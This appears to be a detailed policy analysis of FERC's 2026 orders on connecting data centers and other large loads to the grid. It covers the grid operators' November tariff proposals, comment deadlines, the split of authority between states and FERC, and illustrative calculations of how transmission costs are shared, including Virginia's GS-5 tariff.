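The Organization of MISO States (OMS), which represents state regulators in the central United States, listed intervening in MISO's case among its planned steps. Intervening in a FERC case makes an organization a party but does not commit it to a position. OMS's *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO EL26-70-000, June 18, 2026* (2026) also mentions roughly biweekly meetings about large loads and an expectation that MISO and its transmission owners would ask OMS to support a pause. OMS seems to have been preparing to negotiate over the new rules rather than fight the order itself.

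Some parties asked FERC to clarify or reconsider its June findings. According to FERC's August order granting the pause, PJM promised to consider their concerns when it wrote its rules on cost shifting and cost transparency, so at least some of the complaints seem to have been about who pays for upgrades. PJM did not mention a challenge to FERC's jurisdiction.

No state or utility appears to have challenged the June orders in court by early December, although there was time to do so. The Federal Power Act gives a challenger 30 days to request rehearing. If FERC does not act on the request within 30 days, the challenger may treat it as denied and then has 60 days to petition an appeals court. For a request made on the last possible day in July, that period would have ended around October 19 if FERC had not acted.

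The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the states agree with FERC. Courts would probably have dismissed most challenges to preliminary findings, and a state loses little by waiting, because it can still object if FERC accepts a tariff that the state thinks is unlawful. At that point, the state can cite the tariff's language and evidence of its effect on retail customers.

Waiting to object is riskier on the filing of payment agreements with data centers, because FERC's conclusion on that issue was more than preliminary. If a utility or state did not seek rehearing, FERC might later treat its objection as an attempt to reopen a settled matter.

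### The pauses and the decision to file new rules

The requests for more time drew little opposition. In the PJM case, Constellation, a coalition of industrial customers, and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large companies that buy power, supported the pause. The New England States Committee on Electricity, which represents the six states on regional electricity matters, supported a joint request from New England's grid operator and transmission owners. FERC mentioned no answer opposing either request in its New England order (FERC, 2026) or its PJM order.

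State officials had a practical reason to support a delay. They could not speak freely with FERC's commissioners about the cases, but they could try to influence the operators' proposals during drafting. PJM scheduled meetings in July, August and September and an advisory vote on October 28. New York's operator planned a similar series of committee votes. The state's transmission owners told FERC (2026) that they would propose the changes within their own filing rights, either jointly with the operator or separately.

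FERC had invited each operator to defend its existing rules, but Gayed reports that all six proposed new ones. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) described the first five sets of changes as "sweeping". SPP proposed its changes a few days later.

Filing new terms also spared an operator from answering the June order for the time being, so the six operators' actions do not amount to admissions that the old tariffs were unlawful. FERC was putting pressure on the operators too. Commissioner LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators did not, and added, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

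Consumer advocates also seem to have thought change was inevitable. NASUCA's slides for a July meeting, *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load RTO Compliance and the Consumer Response* (2026), describe "five categories of required reforms", although the June orders required only a response.

In August, FERC encouraged the PJM and New England companies that wanted it to end the June case to explain which preliminary findings their new terms would resolve. If FERC accepts the new terms and closes a case, a court might still review them, but it would have no final finding about the old terms to examine.

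### PJM's combined study of power plants and data centers

PJM filed its main proposal, called Fast Energization, on November 16. Under the proposal, PJM would study new power plants and transmission service for large loads together in one 12-month cycle. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), this would reduce the expected time from two years to one and eliminate duplicated work. Developers of plants and large loads would have to show readiness and commit money sooner, which PJM hopes will remove speculative projects.

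Suppose one company plans a 400 MW gas plant and another plans a 400 MW data center a few miles away. Engineers who study the two projects separately may conclude that the grid needs new lines to carry the plant's power out of the area and new lines to bring power in for the data center. A combined study could show that much of the power will travel directly between the two and that the grid needs fewer upgrades. But only one of the projects may get built. If the data center opens without the plant, the grid may lack the lines to serve it, so PJM has good reason to demand stronger evidence of readiness from both.

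The federal case for this proposal is fairly strong. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the grid, and it had accepted several earlier PJM measures to speed up those connections. PJM (2026) listed these measures in its July report on generating capacity, including a fast track for up to ten large projects a year and a way for a new plant to take over a retiring plant's connection rights.

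The studies of large loads are a harder case because they can determine when a retail customer gets power. If a state had its own deadline for serving new customers, a year-long regional study might make the utility miss it.

PJM could cite FERC's June claim of exclusive authority over these studies and argue that it needs to know what the shared grid can carry before any utility can promise service. That argument seems right for the shared network, but it is less convincing if the new cycle also delays work on equipment that connects only the data center. PJM's announcement describes a role for states in the process, which may reduce conflict, but a state and a grid operator cannot agree to change what Congress assigned to FERC.

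Some large customers dislike the plan for practical reasons. John Miller, director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argued in an opinion article, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), that the plan would slow both new power plants and customer connections, and warned that a "mega queue would inject chaos". His association had supported PJM's request for more time in August. The article was not a formal protest at FERC.

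Miller and PJM could both be partly right. A combined study might halve the average wait but still delay a data center that its local utility could have connected quickly. In June, FERC suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large load. PJM's cycle covers more than that study, but it takes about four times as long as FERC's suggested maximum. PJM will probably have to explain why a customer that doesn't need a new power plant should wait for a process designed partly around power plants.

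### Flexible service and the power to interrupt

PJM also proposed to offer the three flexible transmission services from the co-location case to any qualifying large load. Gayed reports that a customer using these services would have to be able to reduce its demand within five minutes of PJM's instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second.

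New England's operator planned the same three kinds of service. Four operators would also use a price to decide when to cut customers on interruptible service. According to a Holland & Knight analysis cited by Gayed, the triggers are:

| Operator | Price at which automatic cuts begin |
|---|---|
| SPP | $25 per megawatt-hour |
| MISO | $100 per megawatt-hour |
| New York | $200 per megawatt-hour |
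| New England | $250 per megawatt-hour |

If the four triggers measure the same kind of price, a data center in SPP would have to accept interruptions much more readily than one in New England. A company that can move computing work to another site might agree to those terms to get connected sooner, but a hospital network probably would not.

A state might object that the operators are deciding which retail customers lose power. This was one of FERC's reasons for rejecting PJM's plan in October. The operators can answer that these cuts would apply only to customers whose suppliers had taken interruptible service. That answer should be fairly strong if FERC keeps distinguishing interruption that someone has requested from interruption imposed on a whole class of customers. It would be weaker if the wait for firm service were so long that a data center had no real alternative.

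PJM's suspension rule is harder to defend. It formally applies to the utility's transmission service, but the utility needs transmission to supply the data center. If the utility could not get another service, it might have to stop serving a retail customer for four months, even where state law required it to continue.

In the co-location case, FERC faulted Exelon and FirstEnergy for making a similar objection without identifying a term that governed retail service. A 120-day suspension would give them a more specific provision to challenge. FERC could say that the utility had accepted the condition in return for cheaper or faster service, and that ignoring a curtailment instruction endangers everyone else on the grid. Those reasons justify some penalty, but not necessarily four months without service. Financial penalties would intrude less on the state's control of retail service. PJM's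 transmission owners said in July that they planned to propose such penalties for customers that exceeded their contractual limits.

PJM also filed a separate proposal on November 16 that would require large loads to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. Data centers often switch to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If many do so at once, the sudden loss of demand can worsen the disturbance.

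This requirement would affect equipment on the customer's side of the meter, and a customer could not avoid it by choosing a different service, so PJM cannot rely on the customer's consent. Its better argument is that the requirement protects the interstate grid and does not change the customer's retail price or supplier. A state could accept that purpose and still object if PJM's tariff placed the duty directly on the data center. PJM could reduce that risk by placing the duty on the transmission customer, as FERC did in June.

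### Fees, upgrades and cost transparency

MISO proposed a non-refundable application fee of $250,000, 25 times SPP's existing fee. Customers would also remain responsible for the upgrades their projects require, even if they never finish building the site. These terms would discourage developers from filing several requests for one data center and reduce the chance that other transmission customers pay for unused lines.

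Because tariffs in Michigan and Louisiana already include exit fees or advance payments, a data center there might have to provide security twice for the same upgrade. MISO could avoid this by counting security posted under a retail agreement, as FERC suggested for PJM.

Who owes the money matters as much as the amount. If MISO charges the utility, the state commission decides how the utility recovers the cost from its retail customers. If MISO charges the data center directly, the proposal looks more like Wright's, and a state could argue that MISO is setting a condition of retail service. The upgrade obligation seems more likely to cause a dispute than the application fee, because a developer pays the fee voluntarily but could owe millions of dollars for upgrades after abandoning a project.

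SPP instead limited how much the whole region would contribute to upgrades for a large load. Gayed gives the limit as $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. The two are equal at 50 MW, so the $25 million limit would apply to any larger data center. For a 300 MW data center, the regional contribution would be at most about $83,000 per megawatt. The per-megawatt limit would apply only to smaller customers, and SPP's existing definition of a large load includes some as small as 10 MW.

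This would reduce the risk, which Kansas regulators had raised with FERC, that households in their state would help pay for regional lines planned for data centers that never open. The state would still decide which of the local utility's customers pay the remaining cost, so it would keep its main power over retail rates. But the local utility's households could be worse off than before if the state commission did not make the data center pay.

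PJM's transmission owners, who had planned to file the cost recovery agreements themselves, were also considering whether FERC's findings on transparency required them to change how they plan local lines. State commissions would probably welcome more information about that planning.

New England's companies planned to publish data on upgrade costs and adopt a standard cost recovery agreement. They also planned not to let on-site generation reduce a data center's regional transmission charges, a stricter rule than PJM's 50 MW netting limit. If a data center used 300 MW and generated all of it on site, its supplier would pay network charges on 250 MW in PJM and on the full 300 MW in New England, unless it chose a more flexible service.

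In the PJM co-location case, FERC told industrial customers that it was regulating only how a transmission charge is calculated. That answer also fits New England's rule, but it doesn't settle whether the charge is reasonable, particularly for a site that rarely takes power from the grid.

### New England's plan for generating capacity

*Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads* (Runge and Czepiel, 2026) covers the grid operators' July reports on generating capacity. New England's was one of the more ambitious. ISO-NE (2026) thought that the region would need to require new large loads to bring new generation, and that its capacity market should not buy capacity to serve them.

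This resembles the PJM plan that FERC rejected in October. New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, has so far avoided the same result by postponing the details. It filed its response to the five categories of reform on November 13 but expects to file detailed capacity rules in 2027, according to its *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. Those rules would include the requirement to bring new capacity and how ISO-NE treats large loads when it calculates how much capacity the region needs.

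As with PJM's plan, the calculation of how much to buy is easier to defend as a federal matter than the requirement to bring capacity. If the rule binds the data center directly, FERC could raise the same objection it raised against PJM. If the rule binds the utility, a state could argue that the operator is deciding what resources the utility must have, which is traditionally the state's decision.

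New England has time to work out an arrangement with its states, since few large data centers have arrived there. The states' committee supported the pause to allow more discussion, but that support did not extend to this requirement. Each state could impose the requirement through its retail rules while the operator adjusts its wholesale purchases to match. That would avoid much of the jurisdictional problem, but it would work across the region only if all six states cooperated.

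### Comment periods in December 2026

FERC had not ruled on any of these November tariff proposals by December 5. Each has a new docket, separate from the June case. Under FERC's regulations, protests and interventions are due 21 days after a rate filing unless FERC's notice sets another date. The table applies that rule to the dates and dockets Gayed lists. It also shows the 60th day after each filing, when new terms can ordinarily take effect if the operator has not asked for a later date.

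| Operator and docket | Filed | Comments due under the 21-day rule | 60th day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England, ER27-484 | November 13 | December 4 | January 12, 2027 |
| New York, ER27-517 | November 16 | December 7 | January 15, 2027 |
| MISO, ER27-526 | November 16 | December 7 | January 15, 2027 |
| PJM, ER27-531 | November 16 | December 7 | January 15, 2027 |
| California, ER27-532 | November 16 | December 7 | January 15, 2027 |
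| SPP, ER27-559, ER27-577 and ER27-578 | November 18 and 19 | December 9 and 10 | January 17 and 18, 2027 |

On these dates, the comment period had just closed for New England and was still open for the other five operators. FERC can extend a comment period. It also often asks for more information about a complicated proposal, and doing so can restart the 60 days.

To become a party, a state commission must file a timely notice of intervention in the new docket, even if it intervened in the June case. A commission that wants to object could wrongly rely on the December 16 deadline for answers in the PJM and New England show cause cases. A company that proposed new terms in time does not currently have to respond to the June order, so there may be nothing in that case to answer. If the commission waits until December 16 to challenge PJM's suspension rule, it may have missed the deadline in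 the docket where FERC will decide whether to accept the rule.

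## Who decides what for one data center

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center in PJM's region and connect it to the local utility's network at 230 kV. The utility owns the nearby transmission lines, and the developer plans no power plant of its own. The project is a fairly ordinary size for a new data center, and it is well above the thresholds of 50 MW and 69 kV that FERC suggested for large loads in June. It also fits the definition FERC accepted from PJM in October, so PJM would list it in the new registry.

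No single government approves an entire data center project. The table shows who decides each step, from the choice of land to the monthly bill, under the law as of early December 2026. "Proposed" means that FERC has made only preliminary findings or has not yet ruled on a grid operator's filing.

| Step | Who decides | Legal source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and building permits | Local governments and state agencies | State land use and permitting law | Settled |
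| Choice of electricity supplier | The state | State law; sections 201 and 212(h) of the Federal Power Act | Settled |
| Request for a physical connection | The utility, under state oversight | State retail rules | States regulate it now; FERC's authority is disputed |
| Request for transmission service | PJM and the utility, under FERC's oversight | Sections 205 and 206; PJM's tariff | Federal authority over PJM's tariff is settled; special terms for large loads are proposed |
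| Grid study | The utility and PJM | Sections 205 and 206; FERC's June order | FERC claims exclusive authority, which no court has tested; deadlines are proposed |
| Upgrades to the shared network | The utility and PJM plan them; the state permits new lines | PJM's tariff; state siting law | Settled |
| Dedicated line and substation | The utility builds them; either government might set the terms | FERC's seven-factor test; state retail rules | Disputed |
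| Operating limits | PJM, if FERC approves | Sections 205 and 206 | Proposed, and partly disputed |
| Transmission charges | FERC | Sections 205 and 206 | Settled, but the guaranteed payment is proposed |
| Retail rate | State commission | Section 201; state law | Settled |

### From the application to the power line

FERC has almost no role in the first two steps. A county can stop the project by refusing to rezone the land. FERC acknowledged in June that states control the siting and construction of the data center itself.

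Next, the developer asks the utility for a physical connection, and the company that will supply the data center's power requests transmission service. If the utility is also the supplier, the developer may notice only its own request.

States already have power over whether a data center gets connected. When AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centers, Ohio's utility commission ordered it to lift the moratorium (PUCO, 2025). Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, concluded that FERC claimed no new authority over retail load in its June orders, so states keep that power for now.

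Virginia wants to regulate the order in which its largest utility, Dominion, connects large customers. In its *Final Order* (2025), the Virginia State Corporation Commission told Dominion to submit the rules for its new large-load queue for review and approval in a formal proceeding. The commission also encouraged Dominion to consider faster connections for customers with ready sites, nearby generation or flexible demand. FERC suggested similar considerations for federal studies seven months later.

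A state-approved queue could weaken the study deadline FERC suggested in June. If the data center were tenth in line, the utility could avoid a conflict by waiting to request transmission service until the data center reached the front. But then the federal deadline would do little to get the data center connected sooner.

After the study, the utility plans the upgrades. FERC explains that other companies and state officials can use PJM's Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee to review and comment on plans for local projects at 230 kV or above. The utility may then need a state certificate before it can build. Dominion's 2022 application to the Virginia State Corporation Commission for one group of line projects included details as small as an extra 25 feet of right-of-way along about 100 feet of line. FERC therefore cannot ensure that the utility builds the line promptly, even though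 it can require a prompt study.

The operating limits would apply to the data center through its supplier. If FERC approves PJM's November proposals, the data center might have to stay connected during brief voltage dips, and it could choose interruptible service. FERC's October ruling makes it unlikely that PJM could simply cut power to all new data centers before other customers.

Transmission charges are more predictable. A formula in PJM's tariff converts each transmission owner's annual costs into a rate per megawatt. For network service, PJM multiplies that rate by the customer's demand at the time of the system peak. If the data center used 200 MW at that time instead of 300 MW, its supplier would pay a third less.

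### A monopoly utility or a choice of suppliers

Most of these steps are the same whether or not the state lets customers choose their supplier. In PJM, the owner of the local lines studies the load through the same local planning process in either case. The main differences are who buys transmission for the data center and who would owe money if the project failed.

| Question | State with a monopoly utility | State with retail choice |
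|---|---|---|
| Who may sell energy to the data center? | The local utility | Any supplier the state allows |
| Who takes transmission service? | The utility | The supplier or the utility, or the data center itself if it takes unbundled service |
| Who would owe FERC's proposed guaranteed payment? | The utility | Whichever of them takes transmission service |
| What does the state commission control? | The whole retail price, and usually the utility's plans for new power plants | Delivery terms, the utility's retail charges, and the rules for suppliers |

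FERC's authority is clearest in the state with retail choice, if the data center takes unbundled transmission there. In the state with a monopoly, FERC has to rely on the utility's duties as a transmission customer, because FERC's authority over bundled service is still undecided.

Retail choice makes the guarantee harder to design. A competitive supplier might have a three-year contract with the data center, while the upgrades could last 40 years. If the data center changed suppliers, someone would have to transfer the guarantee or write a new one. The supplier might also be unable to pay if the project failed.

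A direct agreement between the data center and the transmission owner avoids this problem because the obligation stays with the customer. This may partly explain why the agreements FERC has accepted come from Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio, which all have retail choice. FERC has asked whether such an agreement could replace the supplier's guarantee, and that seems the better arrangement in a state with retail choice.

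The state also keeps control of the local utility's terms when another company sells the energy. In Ohio, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several competitive suppliers backed one settlement over AEP Ohio's data center tariff. AEP Ohio, PUCO's staff and the state's consumer advocate backed another, which PUCO adopted. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) objected that the tariff discriminated against one kind of customer and was not supported by enough evidence. PUCO later added a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

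### What the upgrades do to the transmission rate

The figures in this cost example are illustrative. The data center is in a transmission zone with 10,000 MW of load and $500 million a year in transmission costs, so the rate is $50,000 per MW per year. Serving the data center requires upgrades that add $10.8 million a year, and the zone pays for all of them.

| Situation | Costs left to recover each year | Load sharing them | Rate per MW |
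|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $500 million | 10,000 MW | $50,000 |
| Upgrades built, all 300 MW arrive | $510.8 million | 10,300 MW | $49,592 |
| Upgrades built, no new load arrives | $510.8 million | 10,000 MW | $51,080 |
| No new load arrives, but the zone receives a guaranteed payment | $495.9 million | 10,000 MW | $49,592 |

If the data center opens as planned, everyone else benefits because its supplier pays about $14.9 million a year for transmission, $4.1 million more than the upgrades cost. If it never opens, existing customers pay the full $10.8 million for the upgrades.

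The guarantee in the last row is for 300 MW at $49,592 per MW, or about $14.9 million. The transmission owner subtracts that money from its costs and divides the remaining costs among the original 10,000 MW, which restores the lower rate. FERC's proposed cost recovery agreement would work roughly this way.

The other customers would break even if the data center reached only 216 MW, or 72% of its planned size. The rate would then be exactly $50,000.

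A smaller guarantee gives less protection. ComEd's agreement with Aligned guarantees about 64% of the revenue expected from the full load, or $9.5 million a year in this example. If the data center never opened, the rate would be about $50,128, which is below $51,080 but still slightly above the original rate.

Even a full guarantee would not keep other customers' rate in this zone from rising if the upgrades cost more than $15 million a year. At $20 million a year, the rate would rise from $50,000 to about $50,485, even if all 300 MW arrived on time and the data center's supplier paid the standard rate in full. A guarantee at that higher rate would make up for missing load, but it would not bring the rate back to $50,000. FERC left PJM free to suggest other ways of setting the minimum payment, and one based on the actual cost of the upgrades would address this.

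If the guarantee ended after 10 years and the data center had still not opened, the rate would go back up to $51,080, assuming nothing else had changed.

### How the state divides the utility's bill

FERC's remedy protects transmission customers from one another. To see what it does for households, suppose the utility serving the data center accounts for 6,000 MW of the zone's load, and cooperatives, city utilities and other suppliers account for the remaining 4,000 MW. The utility is the eligible customer, so it owes the guarantee.

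| If the data center never opens | Without a guarantee | With a full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The utility pays | $306.5 million | $312.4 million |
| The other transmission customers pay | $204.3 million | $198.4 million |
| Total | $510.8 million | $510.8 million |

The guarantee shifts about $6 million a year in costs from the other transmission customers to the utility. That is reasonable between them, since the utility asked for the service. But unless the data center reimburses the utility, the utility's household and business customers could be worse off than they would be without the federal guarantee.

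Only the state can require that reimbursement through the retail contract or tariff. If the data center has to pay the full $14.9 million, the utility's other customers pay $297.6 million, slightly less than the $300 million they paid before the project. If the state requires nothing from the data center, the other customers pay $312.4 million. FERC's transmission rate is $49,592 in both cases.

If the data center opens, the state also has to divide the bill among customers. Charging them by their demand at the peak would assign the data center $14.9 million. If the state's formula assigned it only $10 million, households and other businesses would pay the remaining $4.9 million. FERC could not correct this by changing the transmission rate, which would already be just and reasonable.

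Evidence from Virginia suggests that the choice of formula matters. A study using one of Dominion's cost methods found that existing customers who would belong to a new class for very large users gave Dominion a 3.01% return on the transmission investment assigned to them. The other customers in their old class gave it a 22.41% return. Dominion sets its transmission rates with a different method, so these figures don't measure a subsidy precisely. The Virginia State Corporation Commission still thought the gap was large enough to order Dominion to propose alternatives.

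On July 31, 2026, the commission changed how customer classes share Dominion's transmission costs. Dominion wanted to recover about $1.5 billion, which would have raised a typical household's bill by $2.90 a month. The new split reduced that increase to $0.94, Utility Dive reported. The commission considered the expected growth in large loads and a minimum charge those customers would soon have to pay, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*.

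### Virginia's tariff for very large customers

That minimum charge comes from Rate Schedule GS-5, which the Virginia commission approved in November 2025 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers customers with a demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75%, meaning that their average use is at least three-quarters of their peak. If the invented data center were in Dominion's territory and signed its contract after that date, it would face these terms:

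| Term | GS-5 rule | Effect on a 300 MW data center |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 14 years, including up to four years to reach full demand | The commitment lasts until at least 2041 |
| Minimum transmission and distribution charges | 85% of contracted demand | It pays for at least 255 MW |
| Minimum generation charge | 60% of contracted demand | It pays for at least 180 MW |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit | $450 million, or as little as $135 million |
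| Reducing the contract | Up to 20% without charge, with 36 months' notice | It can give up 60 MW |
| Closing early | An exit fee covering the remaining minimum charges | It owes those charges unless another customer takes over the capacity |

Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year. A customer can give up another 30% of its contracted capacity if someone else agrees to take it.

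These terms would cover most of the cost in the earlier example. If the retail transmission charge equaled the federal rate of $49,592 per MW, the 255 MW minimum would bring in about $12.6 million a year, which is more than the $10.8 million cost of the upgrades but $2.2 million less than the full federal guarantee. If the data center never opened, the Virginia commission would have to decide who paid the difference. If the data center used its right to give up 60 MW, the minimum would fall to $10.1 million, slightly less than the upgrades cost.

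Virginia is not a pure monopoly state, because some large customers can buy energy from competing suppliers. New GS-5 customers who do so must still pay Dominion's minimum generation charge. The state commission reasoned that Dominion has to plan and build power plants years before it knows which customers will leave. The charge makes switching less attractive, so competing suppliers have reason to oppose it. The commission concluded that neither state nor federal law prohibits the charge.

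GS-5 does not fully settle who pays for the dedicated 230 kV line and substation. In its July 2026 order, the commission told Dominion to write a policy requiring data centers to contribute to the cost of such "direct connect" facilities. Dominion would charge the customer the cost of the facilities minus the transmission revenue it expects from that customer. For example, if the facilities cost $100 million and Dominion expected $70 million of qualifying revenue, the data center would pay $30 million. TechInformed reported that Amazon opposed mandatory payments, while Google wanted large customers to have the option of paying.

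This state charge could also help customers of other utilities. When a data center pays for a line upfront, the cost is never added to those that everyone shares, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of the Governor of Virginia. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative was among those that urged the commission to make data centers pay for lines that nobody else needed. A minimum retail charge is less certain to protect the cooperative because it might not reduce federal transmission rates.

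The commission has not decided how to charge for upgrades farther from the data center, such as those that cost $10.8 million a year in the example. It may add their cost to the individual payment or spread it across all GS-5 customers.

Virginia has more control over who pays for a new transmission line than over its total cost. State regulators can make the data center pay for the line, but they cannot freely reduce the return that Dominion earns for building it. The regulators said that FERC limits their power to review utilities' profits on transmission projects, according to *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026).
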